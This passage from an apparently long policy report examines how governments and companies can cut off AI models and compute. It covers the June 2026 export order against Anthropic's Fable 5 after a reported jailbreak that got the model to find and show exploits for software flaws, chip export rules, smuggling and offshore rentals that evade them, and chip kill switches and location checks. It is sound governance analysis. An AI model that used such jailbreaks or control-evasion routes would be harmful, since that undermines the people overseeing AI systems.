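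EU sanctions led to a similar cutoff, even though Microsoft is an American company. On 18 July 2025, the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner in which the Russian oil company Rosneft holds 49.13%. The sanctions froze Nayara's assets in the EU and forbade anyone subject to EU law to provide it with funds or "economic resources". Under the European Commission's guidance, services can count as economic resources. The ban covers Microsoft's European subsidiaries and staff. Within days, Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and office software.

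In its lawsuit in Delhi, Nayara argued that no American or Indian law required the suspension and that Microsoft had given it no notice. India's government said it did not recognise unilateral sanctions. Microsoft restored the service before the hearing, saying it was discussing continuity of service with the EU. Christakis found no public evidence that the EU had ordered either the suspension or the restoration, and no published licence or letter of comfort. He thinks Microsoft most likely acted out of caution, because suspending everything first is the simplest way for a company with staff and systems in many countries to avoid breaking a rule.

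Over-compliance of this kind makes a cutoff go further than the law requires, and sometimes do more damage. Amsterdam Trade Bank, a Dutch bank with a Russian parent, went bankrupt in April 2022 while still solvent. After the United States and Britain sanctioned its parent, other banks blocked its accounts and many of its digital suppliers said they could no longer support it.

### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

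On 12 June 2026, the US government for the first time used export controls to take a working AI model off the market. Anthropic had released the model three days earlier in two versions. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners who defend computer systems.

The order began with a warning from Amazon, a supplier to Anthropic and a major investor in it. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon told officials on Thursday night that it had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

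Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1pm and gave it 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Anthropic did not take them down. A written order arrived at 5:21pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users lost access by about 10pm.

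The order applied only to foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both versions for everyone because the order took effect at once and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Users' locations would not have established their nationality, since foreigners may work in the United States and Americans may live abroad. A mistake could also have led to prosecution, which the letter threatened, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic could not complete the shutdown alone, because cloud companies also offered its models. That evening, it asked AWS to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

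The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it. Anthropic replied that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find some software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the exercise with weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and said they found the same flaws. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom it showed Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was disproportionate.

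Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 30 June, it lifted the controls on both models, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after losing it.

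Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of attempts but also blocked more harmless requests. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. It is hard to tell which of these concessions mattered. The order had concerned foreigners' access, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that Anthropic had announced no clear change on that point.

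Throughout those weeks, Anthropic kept its accelerators and the model's weights, and customers could still use all its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8. The order cut off access to one model but not to chips. A separate rule on remote access to chips followed in November. The order would have stopped a foreign ruler or an outside group that paid for access to Fable 5, but it would have done little against the head of an AI company, whose American employees could lawfully keep running the model inside the company. Such an order also could not disable a copy of the weights that someone else already held.

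### Whether the June order was lawful

Commerce issued the order as an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that a general rule requires. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce had often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but never for a restriction this broad. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed the letter and that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026).

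The letter cited two provisions. One allows Commerce to require a licence when an item may be diverted to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Critics objected that a rule about particular countries could not justify a ban on all foreigners. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the law on emerging technologies requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

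A larger dispute is whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. The user sends a question and receives an answer, but the weights stay on the developer's servers. Commerce's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote access to cloud software as outside export controls, and Mayer Brown notes that all three were still on the department's website. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

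Commerce could reply that a model's answers leak technology. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies, so access might amount to a slow transfer of the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument unconvincing. Engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, with difficulty, yet the rules do not treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

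Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some hacking tools are controlled items, so a model's answer that helped build one might count as technology. Even then, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop such answers; otherwise, it could not justify banning all the harmless ones. But the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

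Past practice weighs against Commerce here, but no court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a page from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it.

The order also influenced companies that had not received one. That same month, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers. Kessler told the House committee that developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate with voluntary reviews. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order should not be read as a deliberate kill switch against Europe or other allies. That seems a fair reading of its purpose, but allied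 users still lost access, which shows that an order can cut off a country without targeting it.

### Pressure through suppliers

The Pentagon had tried a different method on Anthropic that February. US defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5pm on 27 February to agree. He threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply its models without restrictions.

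Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced online that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company, effective immediately.

Taken literally, those words would have cut off Anthropic's compute. The company relies on machines from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell cloud services to the Pentagon and would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Chipmakers that sell to the military would have faced the same choice. Such a boycott would have done far more than the June order, because Anthropic could not have trained or run any model.

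The formal designation that followed on 3 March was much narrower. It relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems. The Justice Department told the court that military contractors could keep using Claude for other work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The government eventually conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's wider ban, but it did not withdraw the ban, and at a hearing in March its lawyer refused to accept an injunction against it.

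The wording of Hegseth's announcement covered cloud and chip companies, but the designation itself did not, and there is no public sign that any of these companies stopped serving Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes damage mostly among customers. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were still offering Anthropic's models in June, although an injunction had by then suspended the ban. The court observed that the Pentagon could enforce such a ban quietly by giving no new contracts to companies that ignored it. A cloud company with large military contracts might therefore drop a customer without receiving a lawful order.

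Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied a law meant for covert sabotage to an open contract dispute. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

Anthropic has done worse in the federal appeals court in Washington, where it challenged a separate Pentagon designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Companies must challenge this kind of designation directly in that court within 60 days, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation. It upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next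 Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). The designation keeps contractors from using Claude on defence contracts, but it does not stop anyone from renting machines to Anthropic.

The lawsuits also showed that Anthropic had little control over the Pentagon's use of Claude. Judge Lin found it undisputed that once the military or its contractors have installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot see the questions put to it, alter it or shut it down. The limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons existed only in the contract, with no technical means of enforcement, though Forethought had recommended such means for limits of this kind. A government in that position does not have to worry that the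 developer will cut it off.

### Speed, precision and what courts can stop

The June order worked within five hours because one company controlled the service and could withdraw it everywhere with a few commands. The EU's listing of Nayara affected the company's software within days, but only after member states had unanimously agreed on a whole package of measures. When a power seeker is close to acting, the time officials need to decide matters more than the time engineers need to carry out the decision. A letter signed by one cabinet secretary is the fastest instrument in these cases, but it also leaves the fewest people in a position to object.

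None of the cutoffs matched the authorities' intended target exactly. Americans lost access to Fable 5 because of a ban on foreigners, and the ICC nearly lost its email because of a sanction on its prosecutor. In each case, the provider could not, or would not, separate the people the law targeted from its other users. An order that named particular cloud accounts would avoid this problem, if officials knew which accounts a group used.

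Restoring service is technically easy. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back within a day of receiving permission. But customers don't always recover from losing service. Nayara resumed work, while Amsterdam Trade Bank did not survive. An interruption of 19 days might ruin a coup that depended on AI during a particular week, but it would be only a nuisance to someone dismantling a country's institutions over several years.

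Courts have generally moved too slowly to prevent a cutoff. Judge Lin suspended Hegseth's ban 17 days after Anthropic sued and 27 days after he announced it, which is quick for a federal court. Fable 5 and Nayara's software both came back before any judge ruled. Courts also tend to defer to the government on security. Rudolph cites the Congressional Research Service's finding that most challenges to the use of IEEPA have failed. When the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the Pentagon's designation, it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's needs during a war, MeriTalk reported.

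This deference would help a government trying to stop a real plot. Even Judge Lin accepted that officials may act first and hear objections later if they can show urgency, for instance when a suspected terrorist group might move its money. Evidence of a planned coup would presumably meet that test. The same deference would also protect a leader who used the power against opponents, at least for the first few weeks, and a provider has to decide within hours whether to comply. On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic refused an informal demand, but that evening it obeyed a written order, although it thought the order was wrong and no court had tested the legal theory behind it.

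## Can export controls reach chips already installed abroad?

The June order took Anthropic's models offline because an American company controlled the service and obeyed. Some accelerators abroad are in data centers that no American company runs, so the US government cannot shut them down by ordering an American operator to do so. US export law still covers those chips, since almost all of them contain American technology, but that doesn't by itself stop them from running. A government might block future shipments, forbid certain uses of chips already exported, or physically disable them. The United States has blocked shipments for years, and in November 2026 it claimed broad authority to restrict how exported chips are used, but it has no known way to disable them.

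### From shipments to uses

US export rules can require a licence when an item leaves the United States, moves from one foreign country to another, or changes user or purpose within a foreign country. The last of these is called an in-country transfer. It doesn't require the item to move, so US law can apply to a chip that stays where it was installed.

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, even for use elsewhere. A Chinese company could still rent the same chips, because the Commerce Department did not treat remote access as an export. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration introduced a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, and controls on the weights of certain advanced models, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial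 Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Small orders were exempt, up to about 1,700 H100s per recipient each year (26.9 million units of processing performance, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker, 2025).

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule had moved part of the 2023 requirement into a new section of the regulations, so exporters spent a year unsure whether that part had lapsed too. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* stated that it had not. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* noted that outsiders did not know how many chips had been shipped in the meantime.

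Under the guidance, "bona fide operators" of data centers could keep using, storing and servicing chips already delivered to them "until further notice". The wording resembles General Prohibition Ten, an older provision that forbids anyone to use, store or service an item while knowing that it was exported illegally. The bureau was choosing not to use a power that it thought it had. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) points out that the bureau neither defined a bona fide operator nor gave a date for the further notice.

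### The rule of 19 November 2026

Less than six months later, the bureau restricted the use of chips in foreign data centers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, though the bureau usually writes its own rules. The government issued it as an interim final rule, which skips the usual prior consultation, as Johnson (2026) explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The rule took effect three days after the bureau filed it.

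A supplier now needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives certain companies a "significant volume" of computing power. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are on that list, including China, Iran and North Korea.

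A significant volume means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. To find a chip's figure, one multiplies its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on, and takes the highest result. Speeds that rely on skipping zeros in the data do not count. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

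989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Using 8-bit numbers gives the same answer, because the H100 handles them twice as fast. Nvidia's later B200 scores about 36,000, so roughly 330 B200s reach the limit. The limit is less than half of the yearly allowance for small orders under the AI Diffusion Rule, although that allowance applied to chips shipped to one recipient, while the new limit applies to computing power supplied to a class of customers. In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026), the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero judges the new limit low enough to cover almost any AI data center.

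An operator must add up the compute it supplies from linked data centers, meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. Three linked sites that each supplied 300 H100s to Chinese companies would together exceed the threshold. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider sending the bureau comments on the threshold and on how operators must add up their compute.

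The rule also covers later changes of use. Suppose a Brazilian company lawfully bought 5,000 H100s for local banks and two years later began renting 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer. The company would need a licence even though nothing had crossed a border, and even if it had bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with the original exporter. The rule would still apply if the chips were built into a foreign-made server, because it has no minimum share of American content.

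Data centers that were already supplying such customers have until 17 February 2027, a period of 90 days, to obtain a licence to continue, which officials will grant or refuse case by case. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what people see. Operators that miss the deadline will "face future export restrictions", so for existing services the stated penalty for a forbidden use is the loss of future shipments.

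A second part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026). The commerce secretary can add countries to the list after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

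That last provision matters most for a power seeker outside China. The test for remote access would not cover a Brazilian general or a Malaysian prime minister who used chips at home. But Washington could refuse licences for the next shipments to either country, and could do the same to another country within days. Neither step would affect machines already running in those countries.

Operators may dispute parts of the rule in court. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier rental arrangements "significant but contestable". The June order raised the argument about whether remote use is an export, but that argument is weaker here because the licence applies to the chips, not the service.

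### When an operator abroad refuses

If an operator in a third country lets the deadline pass, keeps its Chinese customers and ignores letters from the US government, its machines will keep running. Only the host state can enter the building or cut its electricity, so American officials have to rely on penalties to make the operator comply.

The 2018 export control act allows up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each wilful violation, and civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction, or $1 billion on a $500 million shipment of chips. These penalties frighten people who have money in the American financial system or hope to travel. Garcia Herrero's figures suggest that many data center operators in Southeast Asia are exposed in this way, since American private equity firms own four of the region's ten largest and European banks hold 19% of the syndicated loans for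 its data centers. A state company with a ruler's protection, local lenders and managers who stay at home has much less to fear.

The US government can also put an operator on the Entity List, so that suppliers would need a licence even to send it American spare parts. A commercial data center has reason to fear this, since it loses its best customers within a few years if it cannot buy the next generation of accelerators. The threat would hardly deter a group that expects to hold power within months, before those losses matter.

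Officials can also put pressure on the host state. The bureau has warned that countries which tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the export control system. Malaysia responded quickly by telling 117 approved data center projects to comply, according to a Financial Times report cited in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). It also advised operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on the US blacklist, according to *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (CNA, 2026). The government had a great deal to protect, since Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion of investment in data centers and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026).

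Operators began looking for other customers within a week. The head of Liquid Compute, a New York startup building an exchange for AI computing, said that data centers in Asia were trying to sell US buyers capacity meant for Chinese companies. The hourly rent of a B300, Nvidia's top GPU, fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to Liquid Compute's index. That period began before the rule came out, so other causes may have contributed, and $7.19 is still far above the $4.55 of a year earlier. This was an easy test, because a data center with other willing customers loses little by obeying. Nobody has yet tested the rule against an operator whose main customer is its own government.

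### Running chips without the manufacturer

An installed accelerator works without Nvidia's permission, using the driver and firmware (the low-level software inside the hardware) it already has. If Nvidia stopped supplying updates, the owner would lose speed improvements, support for newer software and, most seriously, security fixes. Many companies deliberately run years-old versions because they are stable. A group running one fixed set of weights might not notice the lack of updates for a long time, though its machines would become easier for foreign intelligence agencies to break into.

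Hardware failures are harder to ignore. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that during 54 days of Meta's training on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions and faulty GPU memory caused 72. Those 220 failures amount to 1.3% of the chips in 54 days, or about 9% a year.

This rate roughly indicates how fast an unsupported cluster would shrink. It may overstate the losses, because engineers can bring some chips back with a restart or a minor repair, and because large training runs put heavy strain on hardware. For a group without replacement pumps, power supplies and network parts, the rate may be too low, because working chips can sit idle when those parts fail. The table therefore includes a lower and a higher rate, both of which are assumptions.

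| Chips lost each year | Left after 1 year | Left after 3 years | Left after 5 years | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (most faults repairable) | 97% | 91% | 86% | 23 years |
| 9% (Meta's rate, no repairs) | 91% | 75% | 62% | 7 years |
| 20% (supporting parts fail too) | 80% | 51% | 33% | 3 years |

These figures assume that technicians can keep using the healthy chips around a dead one. H100s usually sit eight to a server. If one dead chip disabled a whole server and nobody could move parts between servers, about 47% of the servers would still be intact after a year at Meta's failure rate. Training would suffer more than inference, because the seven good chips in a damaged server can often still serve requests.

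Withdrawing skilled staff would do damage sooner than withholding parts. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) reports between 2.3 and 6.5 failures per thousand server-days on two older Meta clusters. At those rates, a site with 2,000 servers would have about five to thirteen failures a day. Most are fixable, but somebody has to find and fix them. A ruler whose foreign engineers all left within a week could lose more capacity in a month than he would lose to wear in a year, unless he had trained local replacements.

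An embargoed group also falls behind everyone who can still buy chips. If world AI compute kept growing 3.3 times a year, a group that lost 9% of its chips would end the year with about 28% of its former share of the total. This would be a serious handicap in a contest lasting several years against rivals with newer machines, but neither the chip losses nor the smaller share would matter much for a coup planned over weeks or months.

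### Location checks and remote switches

Because export officials cannot see where chips go after delivery, several researchers and legislators want a way to verify chips' locations remotely. Brass and Aarne describe one method in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must have come from within about 200 kilometres. An operator can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it arrive sooner. A chip in Beijing therefore could not appear to be in Singapore unless somebody had extracted its key.

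A location check can expose smuggling, but it does nothing to stop a Chinese developer from renting a chip in Malaysia over the internet, because the chip stays in Malaysia. It also wouldn't stop a ruler from using lawfully imported chips at home to seize power. To prevent that, the United States would need a way to turn the chips off.

Remote disabling could work in two ways. The manufacturer could send a shutdown command, which fails if it never reaches the chip. Or the chip could need a new signed permit every few weeks or months and stop without one. The CNAS report *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) examines renewable permits. A permit is a much stronger control, because chips in a disconnected data center would still stop when their permits expired. But the mechanism has to be in the hardware and resist tampering by people who possess the chip and have time to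 work on it. Only chips made after manufacturers adopted the mechanism would have it, so the millions of accelerators now in service could run without permits until they wore out.

Congress has focused on verifying where chips are. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to equip advanced chips with location verification and to tell the Commerce Department if they learn that a chip has been diverted or tampered with. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location verification. In November 2026, lawmakers were pushing to add several export control measures to the annual defence bill, according to *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026). *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (Washington Sun, December 2026) reported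 that Congress was still weighing stricter chip controls for that bill on 3 December.

Nvidia strongly opposes a compulsory switch. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (August 2025) that the company's GPUs have no such feature and should never have one. He considers a built-in switch a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states will eventually find. He cited the Clipper chip of the 1990s, an encryption device with a backdoor for the US government, in which researchers soon found flaws. He contrasted a built-in switch with software for tracking or wiping a lost phone, which the phone's owner chooses to use. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install.

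Nvidia also has sales to protect. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips contained tracking or shutdown features. Foreign customers who believed that Washington could turn off their data centers would have a strong reason to buy from someone else. Reber's security argument holds up regardless of this commercial motive. The keys used to issue permits for millions of chips would be among the most valuable secrets in the world. A thief or a careless employee could stop hospitals, banks and armed forces in many countries at once, which no single cloud provider's mistake could do.

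Who controls the shutdown switch is an even larger problem if the goal is to prevent a seizure of power. A switch controlled by the US president would be the best available check on a foreign ruler with his own data centers, but a president seeking power could also use it to turn off the machines of opponents, state governments and allies. Requiring several independent institutions to approve each shutdown would reduce that danger but slow the response to a real plot.

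### How Chinese companies have used chips abroad

The best evidence on what export controls achieve comes from China, whose AI industry is large and capable and has faced them since 2022. Chinese companies responded partly by renting computing power abroad. Garcia Herrero cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that this rented power makes up 23% of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32% in 2027. About two-thirds of the overseas demand goes to Southeast Asia.

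No public register shows which customers use which data centers. Garcia Herrero estimates, based on known owners and tenants, that 32% of live capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has links to China. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the figure would be 63%. Officials would have to identify many of these unknown tenants before they could fully enforce the November rule. Intermediaries make users harder to identify. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, in southern Malaysia, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

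Other chips reached China physically. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, CNAS, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that reportedly made deals worth $12 billion with Nvidia, of passing on Nvidia chips. Johnson notes that some of the chips may have gone to China. Grey-market sellers in Shenzhen were asking up to $3.4 million for a B300 server in November 2026, according to Stan. Such high prices mean the controls make chips scarce, but buyers with enough money can still find them.

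In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, of acquiring servers with Nvidia's banned GB300 chips and of using more GB300s in Thailand, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026). If Kratsios was right, the controls failed to keep some of the world's newest accelerators from a well-known company that officials were watching.

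The November rule may do more. People familiar with Moonshot told reporters that its usual six months between major models could stretch to a year or longer if it lost all its overseas computing. A rival, Z.AI, had hoped to finish its next flagship model by the end of 2026, but the new restrictions could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Both forecasts come from anonymous sources, so outsiders cannot easily check them. Z.AI's delay is also partly due to American developers getting better at preventing rivals from training on their models' answers.

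Even if both forecasts prove correct, the companies would keep working but progress more slowly. Chinese chips could do some of the work, though Garcia Herrero estimates that two leading ones, from Huawei and Cambricon, perform 55% to 75% below the H100. The delays concern the training of new models. Moonshot would still have the weights of its existing models and could run them on whatever accelerators it had in China. A power seeker who had finished training before the cutoff could do much the same.

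## What can the host state do to a data center on its soil?

A host state can stop chips that are already running on its soil, while US export law can only keep new ones out of places like Abu Dhabi or Johor. The host state's police can reach a data center within hours, and the state usually owns or regulates the companies that supply electricity and internet connections. A power seeker who rents machines abroad therefore depends on a second government, which may have no quarrel with him but has no duty to protect him. A ruler who uses machines on his own territory is much safer, because he commands the police who could otherwise shut them down.

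### Ways to stop the machines

The times in this table are rough estimates for a host whose ministries, courts and utilities all cooperate.

| Lever | Time to take effect | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Minutes, or a day or two if the site has generators and fuel | Stops every customer in the building |
| Network links | Minutes to hours | The machines keep running and can still serve users on private local lines |
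| Police entry | Hours, once planned | Officers need technicians to tell them what to switch off |
| Court order | Hours to months, depending on how independent the judges are | The operator has to carry it out |
| Staff visas | Days to weeks | The machines run on until faults build up |
| Permits | Weeks to months | The operator can appeal, so this works mostly as a threat |
| Nationalisation | A day to decree, months to gain working control | The operator's knowledge may leave with its staff |

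The fast measures a host state can take against a data center are also the least selective, so the state needs the operator's help to stop one tenant without affecting the others.

The host state can often get a data center operator's help by threatening its employees. In September 2021, Russian officials threatened to prosecute local staff of Apple and Google unless the companies removed an app that Alexei Navalny's movement had built to coordinate opposition votes. Both companies removed it on the first day of the parliamentary election, so Russia did not need access to their servers or passwords.

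Expelling foreign staff also hurts the host. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) relies heavily on migrants, and Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) cites an estimate that only about 15% of the country's AI specialists studied there. A mass expulsion would cripple the UAE's own AI companies as well as the foreign one it targeted.

### Kazakhstan's internet shutdown

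In January 2022, Kazakhstan unintentionally took a large amount of computing offline. Bitcoin miners earn new coins by running specialised chips that compete to add entries to the currency's ledger. After China banned mining in 2021, many miners moved to Kazakhstan. By August 2021, the country had about 18% of the Bitcoin network's computing power, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance.

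Protests over fuel prices began on 2 January and soon became the country's worst unrest since independence. On 5 January, the government shut down the internet nationwide. Miners must constantly exchange small amounts of data with the rest of the Bitcoin network, so their machines became useless even where the electricity stayed on. The network's total computing power fell by more than a tenth within hours. The connection was intermittent for about five days, and mining recovered once it was stable again.

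Mining chips cannot run AI models, but an AI data center would have lost its foreign customers in the same way. Customers inside the country might have fared better. A ministry with its own line to a local data center could keep using its AI while the public internet was down. A ruler who rented AI from abroad would need to exempt his own connection from the shutdown or lose the service during the crackdown. Governments often cut off the internet when they fear an uprising, so a ruler planning to seize power has a practical reason to want the machines in his own country.

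### Stopping a data center and taking it over

A host state will find it much harder to use the machines itself than to shut them down. Police who seize a data center get the building, the cooling and power equipment, the accelerators and the disks. They do not automatically get administrators' credentials, which a system in another country may have to check. Operators generally encrypt their disks and can keep the keys abroad, which would leave the host unable to read the model weights. Cutting the power also erases the machines' working memory, which may contain data the host wanted to seize.

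The operator's software is another obstacle. A large cluster needs programs that assign work to thousands of accelerators, detect faults and route data around broken parts. A hyperscaler writes much of this software itself and may run some of it from other countries. The host could wipe the machines and install publicly available software and an open-weight model. Skilled engineers might manage this in weeks or months, but many of the people who know the site would be foreigners whose employer had just told them to leave. Deliveries of replacement parts would also stop.

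What remained could still be valuable. The American approvals of 2025 allowed 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for each 100 megawatts, by Just Security's account. At that density, the first 200 megawatts of the UAE's new campus would hold about 70,000 chips. Counting each as a B200, with the processing scores used in US export rules:

70,000 × 36,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 160,000 H100s

That is about 13% of the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025. It would not be enough to compete with the leading developers in training, but it could run a very large AI workforce for one government. After a delay, a seizure would therefore let the host run a great deal of inference on a model it already had or could download, though this capacity would shrink each year. The host would probably not get the operator's best model.

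Operators can widen this gap by keeping encryption keys outside the country, preventing local staff from unlocking the machines on their own, and setting the machines to lock if they lose contact with headquarters. Each precaution also makes it easier for the operator or its home state to cut off the host, so a government paying for the building has reason to object.

There appears to be no public case of a state seizing a large AI data center from a foreign operator, but governments have shut smaller foreign-run sites. In May 2024, President Biden ordered MineOne, a company with Chinese majority owners, to remove its equipment from a cryptocurrency mining site in Wyoming within 90 days and to sell the land within 120. The site was within a mile of an air base that controls nuclear missiles. MineOne had bought the land almost two years earlier, and American officials began to investigate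 only after a tip from the public.

Police in Germany moved faster on the day of their raid but needed years to prepare it. In September 2019, more than 600 officers raided a former military bunker in Traben-Trarbach, where a Dutchman ran a data center whose customers included illegal online markets. The police took hundreds of servers as evidence, so they did not need to keep the service running.

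The nearest thing to a nationalised data center was on Sealand, an old sea fort off the English coast whose owners call it an independent country, though no state recognises it. Ryan Lackey and other American entrepreneurs founded HavenCo there in 2000 to host data beyond the reach of other governments. According to the law professor James Grimmelmann, who wrote its history, Sealand's ruling family took over the business in 2002 after falling out with Lackey, who had wanted to offer a film-streaming service likely to provoke copyright owners. The family kept the machines but no longer had Lackey, who understood them best, and the business faded away.

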